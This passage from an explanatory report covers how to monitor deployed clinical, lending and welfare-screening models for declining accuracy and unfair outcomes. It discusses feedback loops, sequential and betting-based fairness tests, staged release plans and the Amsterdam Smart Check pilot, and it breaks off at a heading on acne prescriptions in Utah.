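- **Time-constant selection bias:** doctors may use unrecorded impressions, but the resulting distortion stays the same. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have always had complications 30% of the time, a rise to 45% still reveals a real increase of 15 points. The assumption fails if doctors start to rely more on their own judgement, perhaps because they suspect that the score is getting worse.

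The data can't confirm either assumption. In the worst case Feng and colleagues simulated for the second, doctors changed their behaviour at the same time as the score deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30%.

Even when an assumption holds, doctors' trust in the score can slow detection by leaving few untreated patients to learn from. Suppose the untreated risk of flagged patients falls from 40% to 20%, so the score now exaggerates it. A single standard test would need about 40 untreated flagged patients to detect this reliably. If doctors treat 90% of flagged patients, the hospital has to see about 4,000 patients to collect that many. If they treat half, it has to see about 800. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the score deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients. When it deteriorated for low-risk patients as well, trust made little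 difference, because most of those patients went untreated anyway.

### What randomising treatment buys

Hospitals can avoid these assumptions by assigning some treatments at random, with known probabilities. A patient who had a one in four chance of standard care, and received it, then counts as four patients in the calculation, to make up for similar patients who received the treatment instead.

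In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps. They simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. After each prediction, doctors choose between an early follow-up appointment and ordinary discharge. The researchers monitored three things, each with and without randomised treatment: average accuracy, accuracy within chosen subgroups, and whether predictions were overconfident for any subgroup.

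Randomising sped up detection when the model became less accurate for patients given a follow-up appointment, the less common choice. It slowed detection when the model became less accurate for patients discharged without one, because randomising reduced their number. Checking for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the methods that corrected for treatment, and it worked about equally well without randomising. Its results are harder to interpret because it may flag a model that was poorly calibrated from the start. Monitoring without any correction was the fastest method when the whole population changed, but it could be among the slowest when only a subgroup did.

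The main drawback of randomising is that some patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. In the earlier example, leaving 40 flagged patients untreated would cause about 12 extra complications if the score was still accurate. Randomising is easier to defend when doctors don't know whether the treatment works, or for patients close to the threshold for treatment. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care regardless of the model's prediction. Because these groups are difficult to set up, other approaches monitor data that the model has already influenced.

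Random assignment can also reveal whether predictions change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before training a model, then comparing the outcomes of people who received different predictions. For an outcome with an average rate r and a difference of d between the groups, their formula for the number of people needed in each group simplifies to

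3.84 × 2r(1 − r) / d²

If one prediction leads to complications in 40% of patients and the other in 30%, the formula gives about 175 people per group. If the rates are 40% and 39%, it gives about 18,400. Trials of these sizes have only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many people. An affordable or ethical trial may therefore be unable to detect a small effect that could build up over many rounds.

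### A nausea calculator during the pandemic

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also tested their method on real records from 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, by simulating the monitoring of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on records from January 2018 to May 2019, then left it fixed. The next 200 patients provided a baseline, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs from a list, and assumed conditional exchangeability.

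Their method and a Bayesian alternative both raised an alarm in late 2020, about a year after monitoring began. The researchers offer several possible causes. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. They could not tell from the alarm which of these was responsible.

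They also tested a version that retrained after every ten patients, monitoring it from October 2020. The monitoring raised no alarm, and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both versions were weak predictors. The two tests covered different periods, so the lack of an alarm in the second does not prove that retraining prevented one.

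The study shows that the method can run on ordinary hospital data, but it is less informative about feedback because the researchers replayed old records and the model's scores had not guided anyone's treatment. They also set the limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period. The change in drug practice makes the results harder to interpret, because patients who received only one of the listed drugs counted as untreated. A change in how often doctors gave one drug could therefore alter the results even if the model's predictions of untreated risk were still accurate.

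### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Comparing groups requires a way to tell who belongs to each. Coots and colleagues note that US law prohibits lenders from collecting applicants' race or gender for non-mortgage loans. The platform they audited estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Regulators have used the same method for race, but it may substantially understate disparities.

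Suppose a lender approves 60% of Blue applicants and 50% of Green applicants. The groups are the same size, and a proxy labels 80% of each group correctly. If its mistakes are random, the approval rate will be 58% among people labelled Blue and 52% among those labelled Green, so a 10-point gap looks like a 6-point gap. If the proxy became less accurate over time, the gap would appear to shrink.

A proxy's mistakes can exaggerate a gap when they aren't random. For example, a proxy might mislabel Green applicants as Blue when they live in richer, mostly Blue areas, and the lender might approve 70% of them but only 45% of other Green applicants. The approval rates would then be 62% for applicants labeled Blue and 48% for those labeled Green, and the gap would look like 14 points. It helps to check a proxy against a sample of people who have stated their own group, and to repeat the check as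 the population changes.

Small groups are difficult to monitor even with perfect labels. If a group has 20 applicants a month and an approval rate near 50%, the monthly rate has a margin of error of about 22 points. Pooling a year of data reduces this to about six. Dividing people by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands creates 40 subgroups, and testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about two by chance at every check. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect. In simulations by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, monitoring subgroups worked better than monitoring the average in some cases and worse in others, depending partly on whether the chosen subgroups matched the people affected. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on how the system could harm them, and to use a wider search to find questions for further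 study.

Collecting better group data creates a privacy risk, because records of ethnicity or health could leak, or an organisation could use them to discriminate. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 two European data protection bodies recommended that organisations use such data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. According to Mondaq, they also wanted to limit this use to cases where the possible harm from bias is sufficiently serious.

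One reply is that not collecting the data doesn't remove the bias, and makes it harder for the people affected to prove. Proxies also harm privacy, because using them means guessing someone's ethnicity without asking. An organisation can reduce the risk by giving only auditors access to group labels, and not the people or models that make decisions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the conditions. A provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must control access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or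 the retention period has ended.

Deleting group labels early makes it harder to measure harms that take years to appear. A lender that deletes them after its first audit can still compare approval rates from saved totals, but it can't compare how often each group's three-year loans later default. It could instead keep the labels for a random sample of borrowers until their loans end, and then save only the totals. This would expose fewer people's data than keeping everyone's labels, but the margins of error would be wider, especially for small groups.

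## Setting an alarm that can be checked every day

After choosing what to measure, a developer must decide how bad a reading has to be before anyone acts on it. Readings vary by chance, so some will look bad even when nothing is wrong. A monitor raises an alarm when the evidence of harm crosses a limit set in advance, and that limit has to account for how often someone checks the readings.

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. At the usual 5% level, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated what happens when someone repeats such a test as the data accumulate. With 20 looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. This is lower than the 64% for 20 tests on separate data, because each look reuses most of the data from the one before. The chance keeps rising with more looks,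 so a lender that runs a 5% test every day and never stops is certain to find a gap eventually, even if its system is fair.

Checking only once, at the end, is also a poor choice because it can prolong harm. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes this ethical problem in clinical trials, where patients may keep receiving a treatment after the data could have shown that it was inferior. Borrowers and patients face the same risk from a harmful model when a monitor waits for a fixed number of cases before checking it.

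### Four rules for repeated checking

Statisticians have developed several ways to look repeatedly without losing control of false alarms.

| Method | Update | Alarm | Guarantee if nothing is wrong | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned interim looks | Repeat an ordinary test on all the data so far | p-value below a stricter level, such as 1.07% at each of ten looks | 5% chance of a false alarm over the planned looks | A trial period with a fixed end |
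| Wald's sequential test | Multiply a ratio by how much likelier the new case is under harm than under normal operation | Ratio reaches about 16 (all-clear at 0.21) | About a 5% chance of a false alarm | A choice between two stated rates |
| CUSUM | The same, but start again from 1 whenever the ratio is below 1 | Ratio reaches a chosen limit | A minimum average time to a false alarm | A change at an unknown time in a system that runs for years |
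| Betting | Multiply wealth by 1 + stake × difference between the groups | Wealth reaches 20 | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm, ever | An open-ended audit of equal treatment |

According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that looking at the data ten times without adjustment raises the false alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and that using a significance level of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also stressed that a trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. If a lender plans ten monthly reviews and then adds an eleventh, the 5% rate is no longer guaranteed.

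Abraham Wald's test, from the 1940s, lets the data decide when to stop. Suppose a hospital tolerates a 10% error rate from a risk score and considers 20% harmful. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each error doubles the ratio. A correct prediction is 80/90 as likely, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.89. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing the harm, the limits are

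alarm at (1 − β)/α, all-clear at β/(1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are approximately 16 and 0.21. When the true rate is 20%, the test stops after 40 to 50 cases on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 70. The test distinguishes only between the two rates the hospital stated. If the true rate is around 15%, it will still stop, and will raise the alarm about a third of the time.

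### Betting that a system is unfair

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a gambler who bets that a system is unfair, and treat the gambler's winnings as evidence. Take a lender that decides on applicants in pairs, one Blue and one Green. The gambler starts with wealth of 1 and chooses a stake before each pair. After the lender's decisions,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × difference)

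The difference is 1 if the lender accepts only the Blue applicant, −1 if it accepts only the Green one, and 0 if it accepts or rejects both. With a stake of 0.2, these outcomes raise wealth by 20%, lower it by 20% or leave it unchanged, respectively. A negative stake is a bet that the lender favours Green. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20.

If the lender accepts both groups at the same rate, a gain is exactly as likely as a loss of the same size, so the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes the gambler chooses. Imagine 1,000 gamblers auditing 1,000 fair lenders, each stopping on reaching 20. They start with 1,000 between them and their average total stays at 1,000, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5%, can reach 20. This limit on false alarms holds however long they play and however often they check, which makes the method an "anytime-valid" test. For the limit to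 hold, the gambler must choose each stake before seeing the pair.

The time to an alarm depends on the gap. If the lender accepts 60% of Blue and 50% of Green applicants, the gambler wins on 30% of pairs and loses on 20%. With a stake of s, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.3 × ln(1 + s) + 0.2 × ln(1 − s)

per pair. This is largest at s = 0.2, where it is about 0.01. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the alarm takes about 300 pairs. Luck makes a big difference, and roughly one audit in ten would finish within 90 pairs while another one in ten would need more than 600.

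| Acceptance rates | Best fixed stake | Average pairs to alarm | Time at 1,000 pairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.2 | 300 | 9 days |
| 55% and 50% | 0.1 | 1,200 | 5 weeks |
| 52% and 50% | 0.04 | 7,500 | 7.5 months |
| 51% and 50% | 0.02 | 30,000 | 2.5 years |

In practice nobody knows the gap in advance, so the gambler may choose a bad stake. A gambler who stakes 0.2 when the gap is two points will usually lose wealth and may never raise the alarm, even though the system is unfair. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after every pair with a learning rule called Online Newton Step. The stake starts at zero, moves towards values that would have increased the gambler's wealth so far, and always stays between minus one half and one half.

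The basic test also treats any gap as unfair. If a lender is allowed a gap of up to five percentage points, Chugg and colleagues subtract that tolerance from the difference before applying the stake. They run one bet in each direction and raise the alarm when either reaches 40, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The wait then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With rates of 60% and 50% and a five-point tolerance, the wait is about 1,500 pairs, five times the wait with no tolerance.

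Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit default, census and health insurance data. They compared it with an ordinary test repeated on successive batches, with and without a correction for the repetition. The uncorrected test occasionally raised a true alarm sooner, but it had a very high false alarm rate. The corrected test was usually slower than the betting method. In another experiment, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method again did better than the corrected tests, which also exceeded their intended false alarm rate in quite a few runs because they assume the data don't change over time. The method also worked when the auditor sampled some regions more heavily than others and reweighted the data, although alarms took longer. It can't correct for outcomes that are missing or biased in other ways.

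### Gaps too small to catch in time

A gap one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect. A better test would not help much, since the average wait that Chugg and colleagues prove for their method is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. The long wait matters for harms that start small and grow. Suppose a two-point gap widens by 10% a month through feedback, and the lender sees 1,000 pairs a month. Even with ideal stakes, the alarm would come after nearly five months, when the gap had passed three points. A lender that sees 100 pairs a month would wait much longer, and the gap would be much larger by then.

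A monitor gives little protection against a gap that takes years to detect. This is a good argument for careful design before launch, and also a reason to monitor the steps that lead to the harm. In the Eutopia simulation, detecting the one-point gap in approval rates would take about 30,000 pairs at acceptance rates near 50%, but any reasonable test would have detected the men's fourfold lead in applications almost at once.

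### Testing for unfairness and testing for change

Detecting that a system has changed is different from detecting that it is unfair. If a lender has had a ten-point gap between two groups since its first day, a detector that learns what is normal from the first few months will treat the gap as normal and raise no alarm. A lender can also change a great deal without becoming unfair, for instance by approving more people from both groups.

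A test for unfairness can be slow to detect change. In the betting example, average wealth stays at 1 while the lender is fair, but a few lucky gamblers hold most of it. A typical gambler with a fixed stake of 0.2 loses about 1% of their wealth per pair. If a ten-point gap opens after 3,000 fair pairs, that gambler will need about 3,300 more pairs to reach a wealth of 20, mostly to recover earlier losses. Chugg and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using adjustable stakes, which shrink towards zero while the decisions look fair.

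CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with it directly. Its rule is

new ratio = likelihood ratio of the new case × the larger of the old ratio and 1

A long period of good results therefore can't offset a later problem and hide it. However, a CUSUM monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Its guarantee covers the average number of cases before that happens, called the average run length. The developer has to weigh this against detection delay, which is the time or number of cases between the start of a harm and the alarm.

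The next table uses the hospital score again, with an error rate that jumps from 10% to 20%. The figures are approximate and assume the hospital scores 20 patients a day.

| Alarm limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 cases (7 weeks) | 60 cases (3 days) |
| 300 | 11,000 cases (18 months) | 110 cases (6 days) |
| 3,000 | 110,000 cases (15 years) | 165 cases (8 days) |

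Making false alarms ten times rarer delays a true alarm by only about 50 cases, so a hospital in this position should choose a high limit. Staff who investigate a false alarm every seven weeks may stop taking the alarms seriously. The added delay is much longer for small changes. If the error rate rises only from 10% to 12%, and the hospital tunes CUSUM to detect that change, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 1,100 cases, or nearly eight weeks.

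To calculate these run lengths, the hospital has to know how the score behaves when it works normally. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a guarantee that needs much less information. It replaces the likelihood ratio with a bet that doesn't gain on average while the system is normal, and proves that an alarm limit of 1,000 then gives an average run length of at least 1,000 cases. For CUSUM, this limit is very cautious. In the hospital example, it would give false alarms about 38,000 cases apart, with a detection delay of about 140 cases. A limit of 30 would be enough for an average run length of 1,000 cases.

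When there is no reliable record of normal behaviour, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which adds 1 to the old ratio, whereas CUSUM takes the larger of the two. With the same limit, it has the same guarantee and never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. They demonstrated it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, looking for a rise in the average winning margin from −1 or below to above 1. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and set the limit so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. A monitor of loan sizes or waiting times could work the same way, without a model of how they normally vary. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes these detectors as the first with a proven average run length for many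 problems of this kind. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that each basic detector, like CUSUM, needs only a constant amount of memory.

A developer might prefer a 95% chance of never having a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show that this is possible, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a change if the system has behaved well for a long time beforehand. The delay grows with the logarithm of that time.

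### Watching many groups at once

A hospital may want to monitor a model on ten kinds of scan, or a lender on 40 subgroups. The standard approach runs a separate bet on each group and raises the alarm limit in proportion to the number of groups, so with ten groups, the wealth of one bet has to reach 200 rather than 20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to combine the evidence instead. An auditor can average the wealth of the ten bets or multiply it together, and still sound the alarm at 20. The paper's balanced test adds half the average to half the product.

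The invented figures below show how these rules differ.

| | All ten groups have wealth of 1.5 | One group has 400, nine have 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest wealth (limit 200) | 1.5 | 400, alarm |
| Average (limit 20) | 1.5 | 40, alarm |
| Product (limit 20) | 58, alarm | 0.8 |
| Balanced (limit 20) | 30, alarm | 21, alarm |

Multiplying detects a weak problem that affects everyone, while averaging detects a severe problem that affects a single group. The balanced test is rarely the fastest, but it is never much slower than the fastest.

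Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams of data with a false alarm limit of 1%. When only a few streams had a problem, the product test had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the other three tests raised one much sooner, after similar times. When 30% of the streams had a problem, all four took about the same time. At 75%, the product and balanced tests typically raised an alarm within 50 steps, sooner than the other two.

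The same pattern appeared with ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images. It made biased predictions on eight of ten kinds of image, and the product and balanced tests detected the bias fastest. After the researchers corrected the predictions on every kind except colon endoscopy, the highest-wealth and average tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

An alarm from any of these tests means something is wrong in at least one group. The balanced test may not show which one, so someone still has to investigate. Multiplying is safe only if the streams are independent, which is doubtful if the same patients appear in several of them.

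### Auditing from outside

Outside auditors often can't see a system's normal stream of decisions, so they have to submit test cases, each of which may cost money. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. It used a version of Wald's test to decide whether a model's gap between men and women was above or below five points, with at most 4,000 queries. Some simulated auditors saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions, while others saw its logits, the raw scores behind those decisions. The table covers one type of model on two census datasets.

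| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries, decisions only | Correct verdicts, decisions only | Average queries, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 77 |
| California, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 708 |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 3,329 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 2,512 |

Audits needed few queries to find a large violation, and logits made the search faster. Near the five-point limit, most audits ended without a verdict. In the last row, 80% of runs were inconclusive, whereas a single test on all 3,362 available cases got the right answer every time. Stopping early therefore saves the most queries when the answer is obvious. Equal opportunity was harder to audit, partly because it counts only people who actually earned over $50,000, which leaves fewer cases.

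Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for their stopping limits. The audits based on logits compare groups' average scores, which can differ even when the groups receive positive decisions at equal rates. Access to logits is useful for directing an investigation, but the final verdict should rest on the decisions.

### Audits that choose their next case

An auditor looking for a model's weaknesses usually doesn't test at random. After finding two errors on notes about housing, the auditor will try more notes about housing. This breaks the assumptions of ordinary tests, and the results don't measure average performance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that betting still works, because the auditor may use everything seen so far to choose the next bet. Here the auditor bets against the claim that the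 model reaches a target accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases.

Suppose the target is 83% and the auditor bets that accuracy in one category is 63%. Each error multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If the true accuracy in that category is 58%, wealth will reach 20 after about 18 cases. If the auditor made the same bet but sampled cases at random from all categories, and the model's overall accuracy was 88%, the auditor would usually lose wealth.

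Zhou and colleagues tested this on science questions with a simulated model that did badly on advanced chemistry. An auditor that knew the weakness in advance could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. One that had to find the weakness needed more questions, but did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. The most sensitive test combined a running estimate of the failure rate with the Shiryaev–Roberts method, which helped because the auditor's early guesses were often wrong.

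They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators labeled 81 notes for each of 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons with the model. The model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor did not receive the category of each case, but it learned from the text to concentrate on categories where agreement was low.

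Passing such an audit is harder to interpret than failing it. The auditor has to set a budget for how many cases it will use to look for a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at clearing the model before that budget runs out, because the auditor might still find something. Even afterwards, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a weakness. In the experiments, auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had real weaknesses. A pass is evidence that the model is sound in general only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that existed.

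### Monitors for systems that keep changing

A regulator may want a continuous estimate of how unfair a system is, as well as an alarm. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, survey monitors that provide such an estimate. After each decision, the monitor gives an interval that should contain the true value, such as a gap of three to seven points. Cano et al. distinguish two guarantees.

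- **Pointwise:** at any particular moment, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. Over a long enough run, it will almost certainly be wrong at some point.
- **Uniform:** there is at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true value at every moment, including all future ones.

The pointwise guarantee is enough for an annual report at a date fixed in advance. Someone who checks every day and acts on the first bad reading needs the uniform guarantee, because repeated checks otherwise raise the chance of a false alarm. The uniform guarantee requires wider intervals. This table applies Cano and colleagues' formulas to a single, constant acceptance rate.

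| Decisions seen | Pointwise margin of error (points) | Uniform margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

For the same precision, daily checking needs about five times as much data.

These figures assume that the acceptance rate never changes. If it can change, the monitor needs some other assumption about how the system behaves. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides both guarantees for systems that behave like Markov chains. If the monitor can observe every state, it works without being given the probabilities of moving between them, as long as the system keeps returning to each state. In simulations of lending and college admissions, an update took less than a millisecond.

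Hidden states make the task much harder. A lender might accept 90% of applicants in lenient periods and 10% in strict ones, switch rarely, and accept half in the long run. After thousands of decisions in a lenient period, a monitor that assumed a constant rate would report with great confidence that the long-run rate was near 90%. To avoid this, Henzinger and colleagues require a limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the system's starting state stops mattering. For a simple acceptance rate, their pointwise formula multiplies the number of observations needed under a constant rate by nine times the mixing time, so a mixing time of 100 decisions requires 900 times as much data. An outside auditor may also have no way to find out the mixing time.

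*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* deals with populations that change because of the decisions themselves. Its monitor requires a change function, a rule that gives the effect of each event on the group's average, but not the lender's policy or the likelihood that people will repay. For example, if repayment adds one point to a borrower's score, it adds 1/N to the average of a group of N people. The monitor subtracts all the changes so far from each new score, which turns scores from different times into estimates of the same starting average. It then adds the changes back to get the current average. The researchers tested this on simulated lending and on a simulated agency that divides its attention between places where incidents occur, and got tight estimates in both.

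The result depends heavily on the change function. Suppose a group's average starts at 50 and the monitor assumes that it rises by 0.24 points a round, but it really rises by 0.12. After 10 rounds the monitor's estimate will be about 0.6 points too high, and after 100 rounds about 6 points. More data will narrow the interval around the wrong number. A developer should test the change function separately, for instance by comparing predicted and actual scores in a fresh sample every few months. This monitor also gives only the pointwise guarantee, so it isn't suitable by itself for an alarm that someone checks every day.

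### No certificate for the indefinite future

No monitor can give a useful estimate of a system's long-run fairness without some assumption about how the system may change. Cano and colleagues prove this with two example systems. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 0 for the first k steps and 1 from then on. Their long-run averages are 0 and 1, but a monitor can't tell them apart until the second one switches. If a monitor rules out a long-run average of 1 after seeing only 0s, it will be wrong about some system that switches later, because k can be arbitrarily large. Similarly, after a million equal lending decisions, a monitor still can't rule out that the lender will reject every Green applicant from the next day onwards.

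The proof doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. A monitor can always calculate the exact acceptance rate since launch, and that rate can't change quickly. After 10,000 decisions, the next 100 can change it by at most one percentage point, whatever the lender does. But this also makes it a poor basis for an alarm. If a lender's acceptance rate for Green applicants drops by ten points after 10,000 decisions about them, the rate since launch takes about 1,100 more decisions to fall by one point. CUSUM or a recent window of data would show the drop much sooner.

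Any certificate that covers the future therefore has to state an assumption, such as a limit on how fast acceptance rates can change, and the period over which it applies. If a lender's gap is between one and three points today and can't widen by more than half a point a month, it will be at most six points in six months. The auditor then has to measure the gap again and check whether the half-point limit held.

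## Releasing a system in stages

The main reason to release a system in stages is that an alarm prevents more harm if it comes while the system still affects few people. A cautious release might have five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system scores real cases beside the existing process, and nobody acts on the scores | Technical faults, too many flags, disagreements with staff | How people react to its decisions |
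| Supervised pilot | A person approves each decision before it takes effect | Mistakes that an expert can recognise | Rare mistakes, and mistakes that experts share |
| Limited release | The system decides for some people, while a comparison group stays with the existing process | Effects on outcomes that appear within the stage | Slow harms and effects of full-scale use |
| Wider release | More places or kinds of people join in steps | Problems in new groups and some effects of scale | Harms that take years |
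| Routine use | The system handles nearly all cases | Rare and slow harms | Which harms it caused, unless a comparison group remains |

Before each stage, the developer should write down which results will allow the next step, which will stop the release, and who decides. Otherwise it is easy to excuse a bad result. Here is an invented plan for a lender that wants to replace its loan officers with a model.

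| Stage | Advance if | Stop if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: 3,000 applications | Approval rates are within three points of the forecast for both groups | The model can't score more than 1% of applications | Head of lending |
| Supervised pilot: 500 applications | Loan officers overrule at most 5% of decisions | They find an error that would have seriously harmed an applicant | Heads of lending and compliance |
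| Limited release: 10,000 loans over a year, half under the old process | The gap in missed payments between groups is at most two points wider than under the old process | A monitor raises an alarm about the gap | Risk committee |
| Wider release: one region at a time | The same limit holds in each region | Either group's applications fall 10% further than in regions still waiting | Risk committee |
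| Routine use | No further stage, but a review every year | Either of the last two limits fails | Risk committee |

Each limit has to suit the size of its stage. If about 5% of borrowers miss a payment, the comparison in the limited release has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so chance alone could easily push the result past a limit of half a point. Staff who look at the results before a stage ends also need a test designed for repeated checks. Anyone on duty should be able to pause the system, but nobody who profits from the next stage should approve it. A new version of the model should go back to an earlier stage, unless a regulator has already agreed to that kind of change.

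### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When people in Amsterdam apply for welfare, a caseworker screens their applications and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find a real problem in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations.

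The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the people it flagged, who faced no consequences, so this worked much like silent running. The city had chosen to measure bias by comparing the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the first model was biased against migrants and men, while caseworkers' mistakes more often affected Dutch nationals and women.

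To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records held 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. Counting each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 does the same for those who didn't deserve investigation. Both groups then have the same rate of problems in the training data, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of risk. The new weights removed most of the gap by nationality on the past applications. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

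From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with real consequences.

| Who screened | More wrongful flags by nationality | More wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost double | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost equal | Men |
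| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and the applications the model flagged were hardly more likely to contain real problems than those caseworkers picked. Running the model silently on current applications might have exposed the excess flags before they affected anyone. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model's cut-off was too low, which would have been easy to fix, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

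Some of that bias may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That is a gap of 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be strong evidence of a real difference. At the 10% rate, detecting the gap reliably would take about 6,400 applicants, or a year at the pilot's pace, and the model would wrongly flag around 700 of them.

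The project team asked for about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and later explained that it would have been very hard for him to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. No pilot could prove the absence of discrimination, because even a very large one leaves some margin of error. The city could instead have set a maximum tolerable difference for each group and used a sample large enough to test it. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city committed to deciding after the pilot whether this way of working was better for Amsterdam's citizens, which is too vague to serve as a condition.

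Critics had objected long before the live test. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, called for the experiment to end in March 2022. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, considered it illegitimate to judge people by data on others' past behaviour. He also warned that balancing the results by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, worse off. Lighthouse Reports' analysis gives this warning some support, because reweighting widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

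Others were uneasy about ending the pilot, including Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, who pointed out that the city would return to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The pilot gave little basis for choosing between the model and the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applicants, although the Pulitzer Center story describes a human also reviewing each application. The staged approach did limit the harm, since the city stopped after three months. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting contract.

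### Acne prescriptions in Utah

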